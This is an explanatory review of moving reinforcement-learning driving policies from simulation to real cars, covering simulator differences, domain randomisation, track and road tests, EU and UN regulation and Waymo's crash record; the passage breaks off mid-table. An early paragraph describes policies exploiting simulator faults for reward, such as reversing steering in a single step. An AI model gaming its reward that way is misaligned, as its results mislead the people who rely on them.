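A real car turns and brakes differently from a simple simulated one because its tyres slip, its steering lags and its weight changes with its load. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin*, Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such differences on an electric car that followed set paths in a closed car park in Leuven. They trained one steering policy on a simple model that ignores wheel slip and another on a detailed model of the car's mechanics.

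| Policy trained on | Average distance from the path, simulated | Average distance from the path, real car |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 17.5 cm | 49 cm |
| Detailed model | 26.3 cm | 35 cm |

A developer who chose between these policies by their simulated scores would have picked the one that did worse on the real car. The simulated and real averages cover different sets of paths, but the simple model's policy also lost more accuracy when compared on the same paths. Its errors were 1.55 to 4.75 times as large on the real car as in simulation, compared with 1.05 to 1.60 times for the detailed model's policy.

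Training can make such errors worse, because a policy earns reward by exploiting any simulator fault that helps it. The simulator in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) let a car switch from full left to full right steering in a single step. A policy that learned to do this would slalom on real hardware, so the researchers deducted 2 points each time it reversed the steering this way.

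A simulator can give the policy a perfect overhead view of its surroundings, but a real car has to build that view from its sensors, which loses accuracy. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built the view from a single forward camera by labelling the pixels and projecting them onto the ground. They compared the result with the true overhead view on 200 frames from CARLA. The area that both views marked as road was 35% of the area that either did. The same measure was below 1% for vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights.

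In the same study's CARLA tests, a policy with perfect views and the simulator's own controls completed 57% of its drives. With commands that a real vehicle could carry out, it completed 37%. When it also switched to the camera-based view, with further training to adapt, it completed 27%. These percentages are rough, since the last comes from 30 drives, but both changes appear to have reduced the completion rate substantially.

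Other road users behave differently from place to place. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a simulated scene in which a policy from Singapore controlled six vehicles in Boston. One vehicle, travelling at about 10 m/s, hit another travelling at about 6 m/s. A third entered an intersection without giving way and caused a second collision. After the policy was trained by self-play on local maps, all six vehicles reached their goals safely. This is one illustrative scene, but it fits Cornelisse and colleagues' finding that a self-play policy collides more often among human drivers than among copies of itself.

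A policy can break a rule that was not scored in training. Most of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected occurred because CARLA's rule differed from their training simulator's. In a road test, the score also depends on when a safety driver decides to take over.

### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation is the most common way to prepare a policy for these differences. The designer gives up on making one simulator exactly right and trains the policy in many versions of it. If ξ stands for the simulator's settings, such as the car's mass and the grip of its tyres, training looks for the policy π with the highest

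E[ J(π, ξ) ]

Here J is the expected total reward under one group of settings, and E is the average over the range the designer draws settings from. According to Voogd and colleagues, the aim is to make that range wide enough to include the real world. A policy that works across the whole range should then work on the real car, even if nobody knows the car's exact settings.

The method began with images. According to *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* (2023), Tobin and colleagues were the first to use it to transfer a system trained only on simulated images to the real world. Researchers have since varied much more than appearance. *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020) describes training a policy for a small robot car with random lighting, textures, camera settings, vehicle dynamics and road layouts. Voogd and colleagues varied their car's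 mass, centre of gravity, wheelbase, suspension and tyre stiffness.

A policy that has to suit many different cars may drive each of them less well. *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Miniature Autonomous Car Racing* (2020) reports that domain randomisation can make a racing policy slower. One remedy is to include the car's characteristics in the policy's input. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *TerraTransfer*, using random coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5 for each simulated car's response to throttle and steering. The policy can then adjust its driving to the car, but an engineer would have to measure those coefficients on a real car.

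Domain randomisation prepares a policy only for the variations the designer included. Suppose the designer varies maximum braking between 6 and 9 m/s². From 50 km/h, the weakest brakes in that range stop the car in 16 metres. On an icy road that allows only 2 m/s², the car needs 48 metres, so a policy that relies on stopping within 16 metres will brake far too late.

The designer could widen that range, but some differences have no setting to vary. Xiong and colleagues' simulator represents vehicles as boxes, so a policy trained in it never sees a brake light or a driver's hand signal, however much the designer varies the boxes. The formula also describes an average, so if icy roads make up one training episode in 10,000, crashes on ice will barely affect the result, just as rare crashes barely affect an ordinary reward.

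Real recordings can supply errors that nobody would have thought to simulate. The policy that Xiaomi put on a small fleet of cars, described in *DriveZero*, was trained on a mix of output from the cars' own perception systems and cleaner, automatically labelled data. It could therefore practise with real missed detections and misplaced objects, but not with any rare sensor failures that never occurred during recording.

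### Letting a virtual car lead the real one

Another approach separates the policy from the real car's mechanics. In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025) let the policy drive a virtual car and used conventional controllers to make the real car follow it.

They first trained a policy in a bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel, neither of which slips. They then trained a second network to predict the policy's next 40 actions, covering four seconds. On the road, the virtual car starts where the real car is, and the software repeats these steps ten times a second:

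1. Apply the network's first predicted action to the virtual car.
2. Steer the real car towards the virtual car's path.
3. Adjust the real car's speed so that it stays one time step, or 0.1 seconds, behind the virtual car.
4. If the real car falls more than two steps behind, hold the virtual car still for a step. If the real car overtakes, move the virtual car forward two steps at once.

The speed controller in step 3 uses

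a = a_v + 1.5(x_v − x) + 1.0(v_v − v)

Here a, x and v are the real car's acceleration, position along the path and speed. The virtual car's acceleration is a_v, and its position and speed one time step earlier are x_v and v_v. If the real car is 20 cm behind its target and 0.1 m/s too slow, the formula adds 0.4 m/s² to the virtual car's acceleration.

The policy drives a virtual car that behaves like the one it trained with, while controllers make the real car follow it and deal with slipping tyres and slow steering. This works only while the controllers can keep the real car close to the virtual one. Steinecker and colleagues say the method may fail when a car drifts, and they suggest restarting the virtual car from the real car's position if the sideways error grows too large.

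They tested the method on a real car called MuCAR-4, on a closed, fully paved site at their university in Munich. The car followed a 1.9 km route of straights and bends that a person had driven beforehand, at speeds of up to about 40 km/h.

| Difference between the real car and its virtual target | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Along the path | 6.8 cm | 50.0 cm |
| Sideways | 2.9 cm | 18.5 cm |
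| Speed | 0.11 m/s | 0.71 m/s |

The largest errors came as the real car pulled away, when the virtual car it was following had to wait for several steps. As the real car stopped, it briefly overtook the virtual car, which had to skip ahead. Between pulling away and stopping, the sideways error stayed below 10 cm.

These errors are small, but they measure only how closely the real car followed the virtual one. If the policy had driven the virtual car into a wall, the real car could have followed with the same accuracy. The researchers did not assess the policy's own driving, and the route had no traffic. They also expect the method to cope with changes in grip and weather, but a single run on one surface could not test this.

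### A longer test with obstacles

The same group went further in *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026), where the policy had to find its own way around obstacles. Its simulator reduces the world to a grid of drivable, semi-drivable and non-drivable ground. On the real car, a neural network builds the same kind of grid from camera and lidar data. The software then shifts and rotates the grid to match the virtual car's position, which would be much harder to do with raw camera images.

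The reward starts with milder penalties for collisions and other bad driving, then raises them over the first 2% of training so that the policy does not learn to stand still. Knox and colleagues had suggested this approach but not tested it. No comparison run used full penalties from the start, so the benefit of starting with milder ones is unclear.

The researchers tested the policy in two cars on a 3 km track with trees, containers, construction barriers, hairpin bends and patches of tall grass. The policy covered 17.3 km without human intervention and reached 33.6 km/h. It had trained with the dimensions of only one of the cars, and the other was 0.7 tonnes heavier. When the researchers sent the policy's commands straight to the heavier car, without a virtual leader, the car failed to take the first bend and stopped in front of an obstacle. This is good evidence that the alignment method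 helps.

Sensing remained a weakness. On its third lap, in rain and growing darkness, the heavier car stopped at a gap it had driven through on the lap before, because its grid now showed the gap as too narrow. Stopping was safe, but a grid that showed a gap as wider than it was could have led to a collision.

A separate experiment used a simpler track without obstacles to measure the effect of sensing. When both cars received identical grids from a stored map, their speeds at matching points differed by 0.15 m/s on average. When each used its own sensors, the difference was 0.32 m/s. About half of that difference therefore seems to have come from what the cars sensed.

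### Training in scenes rebuilt from recorded drives

A policy that works directly from camera images needs a simulator with realistic pictures. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one from recordings of real driving using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge number of coloured, partly transparent blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until the scene matches the recorded images, and can then draw it from nearby viewpoints.

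Gao and colleagues selected 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision from 2,000 hours of human driving. They rebuilt each clip as a separate scene, keeping 3,968 for training and 337 for testing. The policy first learned to recognise its surroundings and imitate the human drivers. The final stage of training alternated between reinforcement learning in the rebuilt scenes and more imitation.

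Four events reduce the reward and end the drive:

- hitting a moving road user
- hitting a stationary object
- straying too far from the human driver's path
- pointing too far away from the human driver's direction

The algorithm uses collisions with moving road users to train only the car's speed, and the other three events to train only its steering. If the car hits a road user ahead, an additional training signal favours slower actions. The policy learns more easily from this signal than from a penalty alone, but it learns to brake for a moving hazard and never to steer around it.

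This reward has no term for progress. It penalizes distance from the nearest point on the human path, so a car parked on the path would lose no points unless something hit it. Imitation pushes the policy to keep moving, and so does the recorded traffic, which drives into any car that stops in its way.

| Policy | Test scenes with a collision | Test scenes with a large deviation |
|---|---|---|
| VAD (imitation) | 33.5% | 31.4% |
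| VADv2 (imitation) | 27.0% | 24.3% |
| RAD, final stage with imitation only | 22.9% | 6.6% |
| RAD, final stage with reinforcement learning only | 14.3% | 8.0% |
| RAD, four reinforcement steps per imitation step | 8.9% | 6.3% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise the threefold reduction in collisions from VADv2, but the comparison with their own imitation-only policy better isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. In that comparison, the number of scenes with a collision still fell substantially, from 77 to 30 out of 337. They seem to have chosen the four-to-one mix using the same scenes. This probably makes the result look slightly better than it is, because the collision rate was 8.9% with that mix but 13.7% with two to one and 12.5% with eight to one.

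The rebuilt scenes are reliable only near the recorded path. Far from it, the camera shows parts of the scene that were never recorded, and the images become noisy. Drives therefore end after a large deviation, so the policy cannot practise recovering from one. Dark scenes and pedestrians also look less realistic, because the method is poor at rendering low light and bodies that change shape. Other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so none will brake to let it in.

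### Giving self-play policies a camera

Self-play policies such as Gigaflow's receive exact positions, while a camera-based car receives images. Simulating realistic images for billions of steps would be extremely slow. In 2026, two groups avoided this by first teaching a policy to drive from exact positions and then teaching it to use camera images.

Xiong and colleagues trained a self-play policy over 2.4 billion simulated km, then froze the part of the network that chooses actions. They replaced the parts that read roads and vehicles with an image network and trained it on 1.83 million real images, each paired with the positions of everything in the scene. Training minimised

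loss = KL(teacher ‖ student) + 0.5 × structural loss

The teacher is the original policy and the student is the camera-based one. The first term keeps the student's action probabilities close to the teacher's, much as Cornelisse and colleagues kept their policy close to human driving. The second term, the structural loss, is small when the student's network and the teacher's treat the same pairs of scenes as alike. Neither term uses what the human driver did, so the recordings don't have to show good driving.

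Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, added an intermediate step. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws each car's view as simple boxes and lines. The camera-based student controls every vehicle, while a teacher that knows the exact positions works out what it would do in each situation the student reaches. This teaches the student to recover from its own mistakes, which recordings of good driving seldom show. Rowe and colleagues then adapted only the student's vision to real images. When they also let its planning change and removed the loss that keeps its internal features stable, its main test score fell from 33.2 to 15.8.

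A teacher with access to the simulator's full state can act on information that the student's camera doesn't capture. If a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, the teacher may brake, but the student's image looks the same as it would with nobody there. The student can at best learn how cautious to be around vans in general.

Both groups tested their policies in HUGSIM, which, like RAD's simulator, uses scenes rebuilt with Gaussian splatting. HUGSIM's HD-Score combines route completion with measures such as time-to-collision and comfort.

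| Policy | HD-Score reported by Xiong and colleagues | HD-Score reported by Rowe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD (imitation) | 0.224 | 0.327 |
| VAD (imitation) | 0.239 | 0.134 |
| LTF (imitation) | 0.360 | 0.237 |
| The group's own camera-based policy | 0.490 | 0.385 |

The two groups even rank the older methods differently, probably because they used different scenes or settings. Xiong and colleagues also changed how the score measures time-to-collision and comfort, because their policy produces one action at a time rather than a planned path. The last row therefore doesn't establish that their policy is better.

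Comparisons within each study are more useful. Xiong and colleagues' teacher scored 0.520 with exact positions, so switching to a camera lowered the score by only 0.03. Rowe and colleagues' policy outscored the same network trained by imitation (0.357). It collided at an average of 7 km/h, compared with 19 km/h for the imitation policy. On the most extreme scenes, where other vehicles may try to hit the car, both self-play policies scored lower than an imitation method because they yielded and got stuck.

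None of this involved a real car. Rowe and colleagues' other benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, uses real camera images but only approximates how a drive would unfold. *Pictura* (2026), which also trains a camera-based policy by self-play, tests it in simulation too. These results suggest that skills learned through self-play can carry over to camera images, but the experiments did not test a real car's brakes and steering, or how people respond to the car.

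### How far have these policies driven?

Two more real-vehicle tests included traffic. Huang and colleagues drove a full-size Ford van on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin, on a single day in December 2025. The van followed another vehicle, passed a parked car and stopped at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian nearby, with 20 trials of each task. The policy succeeded in 90%, 80% and 75% of trials, respectively, far above its 27% success rate in CARLA. These road tests were easier than the simulated ones because the van faced one short task at a time at no more than 15 km/h, while the simulated routes had dense traffic and signals.

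Sivashangaran and colleagues tested whether a one-tenth-scale car could avoid another car at a model intersection. Their best policy avoided it in 21 of 30 trials, compared with 14 for a conventional controller.

The table lists the tests described above. A dash means that the published account of the test gives no figure or detail.

| Test | Distance or trials | Other traffic | Safety driver | Collisions |
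|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voogd and colleagues, closed car park | – | None | – | None reported |
| Steinecker and colleagues, 2025, closed site | 1.9 km | None | – | None reported |
| Steinecker and colleagues, 2026, test track | 17.3 km | None moving | – | None reported |
| Huang and colleagues, two streets | 60 trials | One vehicle or pedestrian at a time | Yes | None reported |
| *DriveZero*, city roads | – | Dense | – | – |
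| Sivashangaran and colleagues, scale model | 30 trials | One car | Not applicable | 9 |

*CRLLK* (Gao, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also reports real-world demonstrations, in this case of a constrained policy. The policy learns how to weigh its objectives during training, but its only task is lane keeping.

The longest measured distance is 17.3 km. By the rule of three, driving that far without a crash rules out only crash rates above about one per 6 km. Showing that a policy meets a limit of one crash per 829,000 km would take 2.5 million km without a crash, about 144,000 times as far. At the average speed of those drives, one car would need about 18 years of continuous driving. Even the loosest limit considered earlier, which counts contacts of any kind, would require more than 4,000 times the distance driven. Combining the tests would not help much, because each used a different policy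 and nearly all the measured distance was free of moving traffic.

Interventions are more common than crashes, so even a short test can measure their rate. In Huang and colleagues' stop-sign task, the safety driver took over in 4 of 20 trials, a rate of 20% (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 44%). Some of these interventions may have prevented a traffic violation rather than a crash. If only one in a thousand would have ended in a crash without the driver, and the car met one such stop sign per kilometre, it would crash once every 5,000 km at the measured rate. That is about 170 times as often as the budget allows.

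The Xiaomi fleet test is the closest of these to ordinary driving because its cars have driven on crowded city roads. Data on the fleet's total distance, interventions and collisions would therefore be more informative than another closed-track test.

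## Do simulated test results hold on tracks and roads?

A car can drive less precisely on a real road than in a simulator and still get the same test result. For example, it might steer 20 cm wider on the road but stop for the pedestrian in both tests. To find out how often the results match, testers have to run the same software through the same scenario in both settings.

### One pedestrian, 1,294 simulations and 23 track runs

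Fremont, Kim and colleagues made this comparison in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) for a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks to detect obstacles. Apollo was not a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the comparison works the same way for any driving software.

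The researchers built a detailed digital copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so this definition includes near misses. About 2% of the runs were unsafe.

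They then picked seven versions to repeat with a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform. Two had been unsafe in simulation, three had been safe but close to unsafe cases, and two had been comfortably safe. They ran each version two to five times.

| Simulator's verdict | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 |

The verdicts agreed in 19 of the 23 runs, or 83%. When the simulator predicted an unsafe run, it was right 63% of the time, and one of those runs ended with the car hitting the dummy. When it predicted a safe run, it was right 93% of the time. These samples are small, so even if we treat repeated runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of "safe" predictions that turn out unsafe is 0.2% to 32%.

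Part of the disagreement came from variation between track runs. Three of the seven versions were safe on some runs and unsafe on others, so a single prediction for each version could match at most 19 runs. The simulator reached that maximum. A simulator would be more useful if it estimated how often each version is unsafe, which requires simulating each one many times.

Comparing distances reveals errors that comparing only the verdicts would miss. In one version, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres on one track run, the only unsafe run that the simulator had predicted would be safe. In another version, the closest distance varied from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs.

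### Why the results differed

Some of the differences came from the test equipment. The dummy's platform could not start automatically at the right moment, so a person started it when a countdown ended. Errors in satellite positioning could also shift the car's starting point. Fremont and colleagues also report that the simulated lidar returned fewer points than the real sensor, and that Apollo ran on different computing hardware in simulation.

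To remove the effect of the dummy's timing, they simulated four track runs five more times each, using the actual timing from the track. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11 units on a measure of the worst mismatch at any point, which combines metres and seconds. Repeated simulations of the same run differed by only 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model the effect of a slight uphill slope. The researchers concluded that their simulator could find useful tests but was not accurate enough to guarantee how the real car would behave.

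They also looked for the cause of each of the six unsafe track runs. In four, Apollo kept switching between giving way and going ahead. In one, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. A simulator that supplied perfect object positions could not have reproduced this detection failure.

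Newer proposals do not always include a physical comparison. In *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, Liu (2026) describes a virtual copy of the road kept up to date with data from real traffic. Liu evaluates the method only in simulation and notes that the accuracy of the virtual copy limits the method's practical value.

### High agreement can hide missed failures

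Versions that were unsafe in simulation made up 2% of the 1,294 simulations in the 2020 study but 35% of its track runs. If the track runs had kept the original proportions, and safe and unsafe predictions had each been right as often as before, agreement between simulation and track would have risen from 83% to 93%. However, about 84% of the unsafe track runs would have come from versions that were safe in simulation.

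That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because 10 of the 15 "safe" runs used versions chosen for being close to failure. But it shows how agreement can rise while the simulator misses most of the failures.

The effect is stronger when failures are rarer. Suppose a car would fail in one of every 10,000 real scenarios, and its developers simulate a million of them.

| Simulator's verdict | Car would fail on the road | Car would pass on the road |
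|---|---|---|
| Fail | 60 | 1,000 |
| Pass | 40 | 998,900 |

The simulator predicts the correct result in 99.9% of scenarios but misses 40% of the failures. A simulator that predicted a pass every time would be correct in 99.99% of scenarios and find no failures. If the developers fixed every failure the simulator found, the car's failure rate would fall only from about one scenario in 10,000 to one in 25,000.

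The share of real failures that a simulator catches is therefore much more informative than overall agreement, but measuring it takes many track runs. To show with 95% confidence that a simulator catches at least 90% of real failures, testers would need to observe 29 real failures, all of which the simulator had predicted. At one failure per 10,000 scenarios, that would take about 290,000 track runs. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people and half a day to set up their scenario, then another half day for around 25 runs. At 25 runs a day, 290,000 runs would take about 32 years.

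Testers can speed this up by choosing difficult physical scenarios, but they should not choose only the ones that failed in simulation. Repeating those on a track reveals false alarms but cannot reveal failures that the simulation missed. The 2020 study found its one missed failure because it also tested versions that had narrowly passed in simulation.

### Putting real parts into the simulation

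Developers can move from pure simulation to a track test by replacing the simulated parts one at a time. *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Based Autonomous Driving Function Development and Evaluation Methodology* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a sequence for a system that follows a path and uses reinforcement learning to avoid pedestrians.

Testing begins with the driving algorithm and a mathematical model of the car, both in software. The next stage is *hardware in the loop*, where the algorithm runs on the controller that will go into the car. One computer simulates the car's motion in real time and sends its speed and position to the controller over the same kind of data link used in a car. Another computer simulates the surroundings. This setup exposes signal delays, as well as commands that no real car could follow, such as an instant switch from left to right steering.

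In the third stage, much as in Feng and colleagues' tests of Autoware, a real car drives around an empty area while its software receives data from a virtual street. Satellite positioning tracks the car, and a virtual car copies its movements. If a virtual pedestrian steps out, the real car brakes, and nobody is hurt if it brakes too late. A real pedestrian can also take part from a separate area, carrying a phone that sends their movements to the virtual street.

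| Test | What becomes real | What is still artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | The driving algorithm | The car, its sensors and all traffic |
| Hardware in the loop | The controller and its signal delays | The car's motion, its surroundings and traffic |
| Real car, virtual traffic | Tyres, brakes, steering and weight | What the car senses of the traffic |
| Test track with dummies | Cameras, lidar and radar | How other road users behave |
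| Public road | Other people | Nothing, but rare dangers seldom occur |

This sequence can help locate a fault. If a car stops in time in hardware-in-the-loop tests but not when it drives among virtual traffic, its tyres, brakes or steering are the likely cause. If it fails only on the track, the sensors are the first thing to check.

Testing with virtual pedestrians can also miss faults. It might have revealed the four planning failures in the 2020 study, but it would probably have missed the collision, because a system that sends virtual pedestrians' positions directly to the driving software skips the detection step that failed. A volunteer who knows the car is in another field may also walk more boldly than someone stepping in front of it.

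### Is the simulated traffic realistic?

A dummy follows a fixed path, but simulated drivers react to the car and to each other, so testers have to check the drivers' decisions as well as their movements. Testers usually record real traffic in one place, simulate traffic there and compare the two. Common measures include speeds, accelerations, gaps between vehicles and time-to-collision.

Comparing averages is a poor way to check whether a simulation reproduces the events that matter most for safety. Suppose drivers in real traffic leave an average gap of 2 seconds, except for one in 1,000 who cuts in and leaves only 0.3 seconds. If the simulated drivers never cut in, their average gap is 2 seconds, compared with 1.998 in real traffic. The averages differ by less than 0.1%, but the simulation contains none of the dangerous gaps.

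Comparing the shortest gaps would reveal this error quickly. A recording of 10,000 gaps should contain about ten that are dangerously short, while the simulation would have none. Testers therefore need to compare the rare extremes as well as the averages, although rarer events require longer recordings.

Even matching the extremes may not be enough, because the order of events matters. In real traffic, a driver usually brakes after someone cuts in. A simulation could match the recordings on the number of short gaps and the amount of hard braking but make the two occur at unrelated times. Too many of its close encounters would then end in crashes.

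Measures of near-crashes are also imperfect guides to crashes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a European Commission analysis of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from recorded driving. If we pick one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, the crash scores as more dangerous on time-to-collision about 83% of the time, and on distance to the vehicle ahead about 88%. Both measures are useful, but simulated traffic that matches real traffic on either could still have the wrong crash rate.

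The simulated roundabout discussed earlier matched the real crash rate, which is a stricter test, but this test is possible only at sites with enough recorded crashes.

### What regulators require

The European Union has the most detailed rules on simulation evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles on set routes, in set areas and in automated parking. Approval may draw on simulations, track tests and road tests, but it "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, where relevant to the vehicle. These include tests in which a pedestrian target crosses the lane at 5 km/h or the vehicle ahead brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² or more.

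A manufacturer that uses simulation also has to show that it is credible. Among other things, it must:

- list the scenarios it used to check the simulator, and the simulator's limitations
- compare simulated and real results, and justify the difference it accepts
- find out which settings affect the results most
- estimate the uncertainty in the results and add a safety margin where necessary
- collect all this in a "simulation handbook" that the authority can audit

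The rules set no figure for how closely simulation must match reality, so the manufacturer proposes a threshold and defends it. This is understandable because a parking system and a city bus need different kinds of accuracy, but the result then depends heavily on the authority's expertise.

In the 2020 track tests, a safety margin wide enough to catch the one missed failure would also have rejected three versions that were safe on every track run. The researchers would have had to treat any simulated distance of up to 5.85 metres as unsafe, instead of 2.5 metres, and six of the seven versions would then have failed in simulation.

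The scenarios used to check the simulator must also be sufficient to show that it will perform "in the same manner" in scenarios outside that set. This requirement may be impossible to meet in full. Good results on many varied scenarios make it more plausible that the simulator will do so, but they can't establish it for a situation that nobody has tried.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated parking and began to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year for that use. It left the rules on simulation unchanged.

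On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two texts under separate treaties. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July that the regulation would be adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027.

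The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a treaty that includes the United States. It does not automatically become law anywhere. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the regulation, and can give notice if it decides it can't.

Both texts call for the manufacturer to provide a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing as required evidence under the global regulation. Virtual tests must meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after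 launch than on strict pass/fail tests.

Much of the detail is unsettled. In October 2026 the working group on these rules considered further work on testing and the credibility of simulations. Britain had pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Japan raised concerns about systems in which a single neural network handles everything from sensing to decisions, because their behaviour is hard to explain or reproduce. This directly affects simulation evidence, since comparing a simulated run with a real one requires reproducible behaviour.

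US federal guidance on automated driving is voluntary. NHTSA is rewriting it and taking comments until 31 July 2027, and the new version may include a chapter on advanced testing methods. UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case and leaves developers to choose their tests and defend them. A developer that relies on simulation therefore has to argue that its simulator is good enough for that purpose.

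### How much weight a simulated pass deserves

Physical tests before launch are too few to replace simulation. A full day of 25 track runs without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 11%. Simulation can cover thousands of variations, including ones too dangerous to stage, and can help choose the track tests most likely to find a fault. In the 2020 study, runs that the simulator predicted would be unsafe were about nine times as likely to be unsafe as the others.

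Engineers can also easily follow up a simulated failure by repeating it on a track, and at worst they lose a day on a false alarm. Simulated passes are harder to check because there are so many, and the few wrong ones look like the rest. With a limit of one crash per 829,000 km, those few could include most of the crashes that matter.

Regulators could collect better evidence on the failures that simulation misses, at little extra cost. Under the EU rules, the authority already chooses the settings for the physical tests and may carry out physical tests of the manufacturer's simulation tools. It could ask the manufacturer to submit a simulated prediction before every track run, and include many runs that the car is predicted to pass. Combined results from many approvals would start to show how often a car fails on the track after a predicted pass.

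## What does the crash record of driverless fleets show?

Driverless taxis have driven far enough on public roads for researchers to count their crashes instead of predicting them. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with nobody at the wheel. Crash data from real traffic don't contain a simulator's errors, but the results still depend heavily on what counts as a crash and which human drivers the cars are compared with.

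### Fifty million driverless miles

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas between 2021 and 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, published this detailed outside comparison in July 2026. The researchers took the mileage from Waymo, the driverless crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the human crashes from state police records.

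The federal file held 1,692 reports from all companies. Many were duplicates, leaving 977 separate incidents. The researchers excluded 239 of these because the automation was not engaged, the car was not on a public road, or there was no real crash (for example, a parking gate arm struck one car). They also excluded two that had no usable description, which left 736.

They then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which biases the count against the driverless cars. They judged 159 of the 736 incidents reportable, and 64 of those involved a Waymo car with no driver.

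| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its fleet had one such crash per 1.26 million km, with a range of about 0.98 to 1.63 million km from sampling error alone. On the streets where it drove, the fleet therefore crashed less often than once per 829,000 km.

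Austin is the exception, but two crashes are too few to establish a rate, as they are compatible with anything from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin, and its rate of injury crashes there was 84% below the company's benchmark for human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues also used descriptions written by the companies to judge who contributed most to each crash. They concluded that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five of the 64 cases and possibly in another five. If all ten count, the fleet was the main cause of a police-reportable crash about once per 8 million km.

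### Different roads, speeds and light

The study left out interstates and freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time. Even on the remaining roads, Waymo's crashes happened in different conditions from human drivers' crashes. Roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less accounted for 48% of Waymo's crashes and 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo had no crashes on roads with limits above 45 mph, where human drivers had 20% of theirs. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

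Nobody has published how many miles Waymo drives at each speed limit or in the dark, so these percentages do not show where it drives well or badly. A fleet that spends most of its time on slow streets will have most of its crashes there, however well it drives. Slow streets also tend to make crashes milder, while dense traffic makes them more frequent, so it is hard to say whether the differences favour Waymo overall.

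The mix of cities has little effect on the comparison. Weighting the four human rates by Waymo's mileage instead of human mileage lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 and Waymo's advantage from 68% to 67%.

The choice of city boundary can affect the comparison much more. The IIHS figure for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo did not operate. The benchmark for the city alone is one police-reported crash involvement per 275,000 km, or 5.9 per million miles. Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 73% below the city benchmark, but only 35% below the figure for the wider area.

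The results also vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, although the interval for that figure just includes no difference. Waymo's cars crashed with cyclists 19% more often than human drivers did, but there were only three such crashes, so the true rate could be much lower or several times higher.

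### One fleet, several crash rates

Waymo's driverless cars reported 372 contacts in the same 50 million miles. The definition of a crash determines how many of them count.

| What counts | Waymo events, 2021–2024 | Per million miles |
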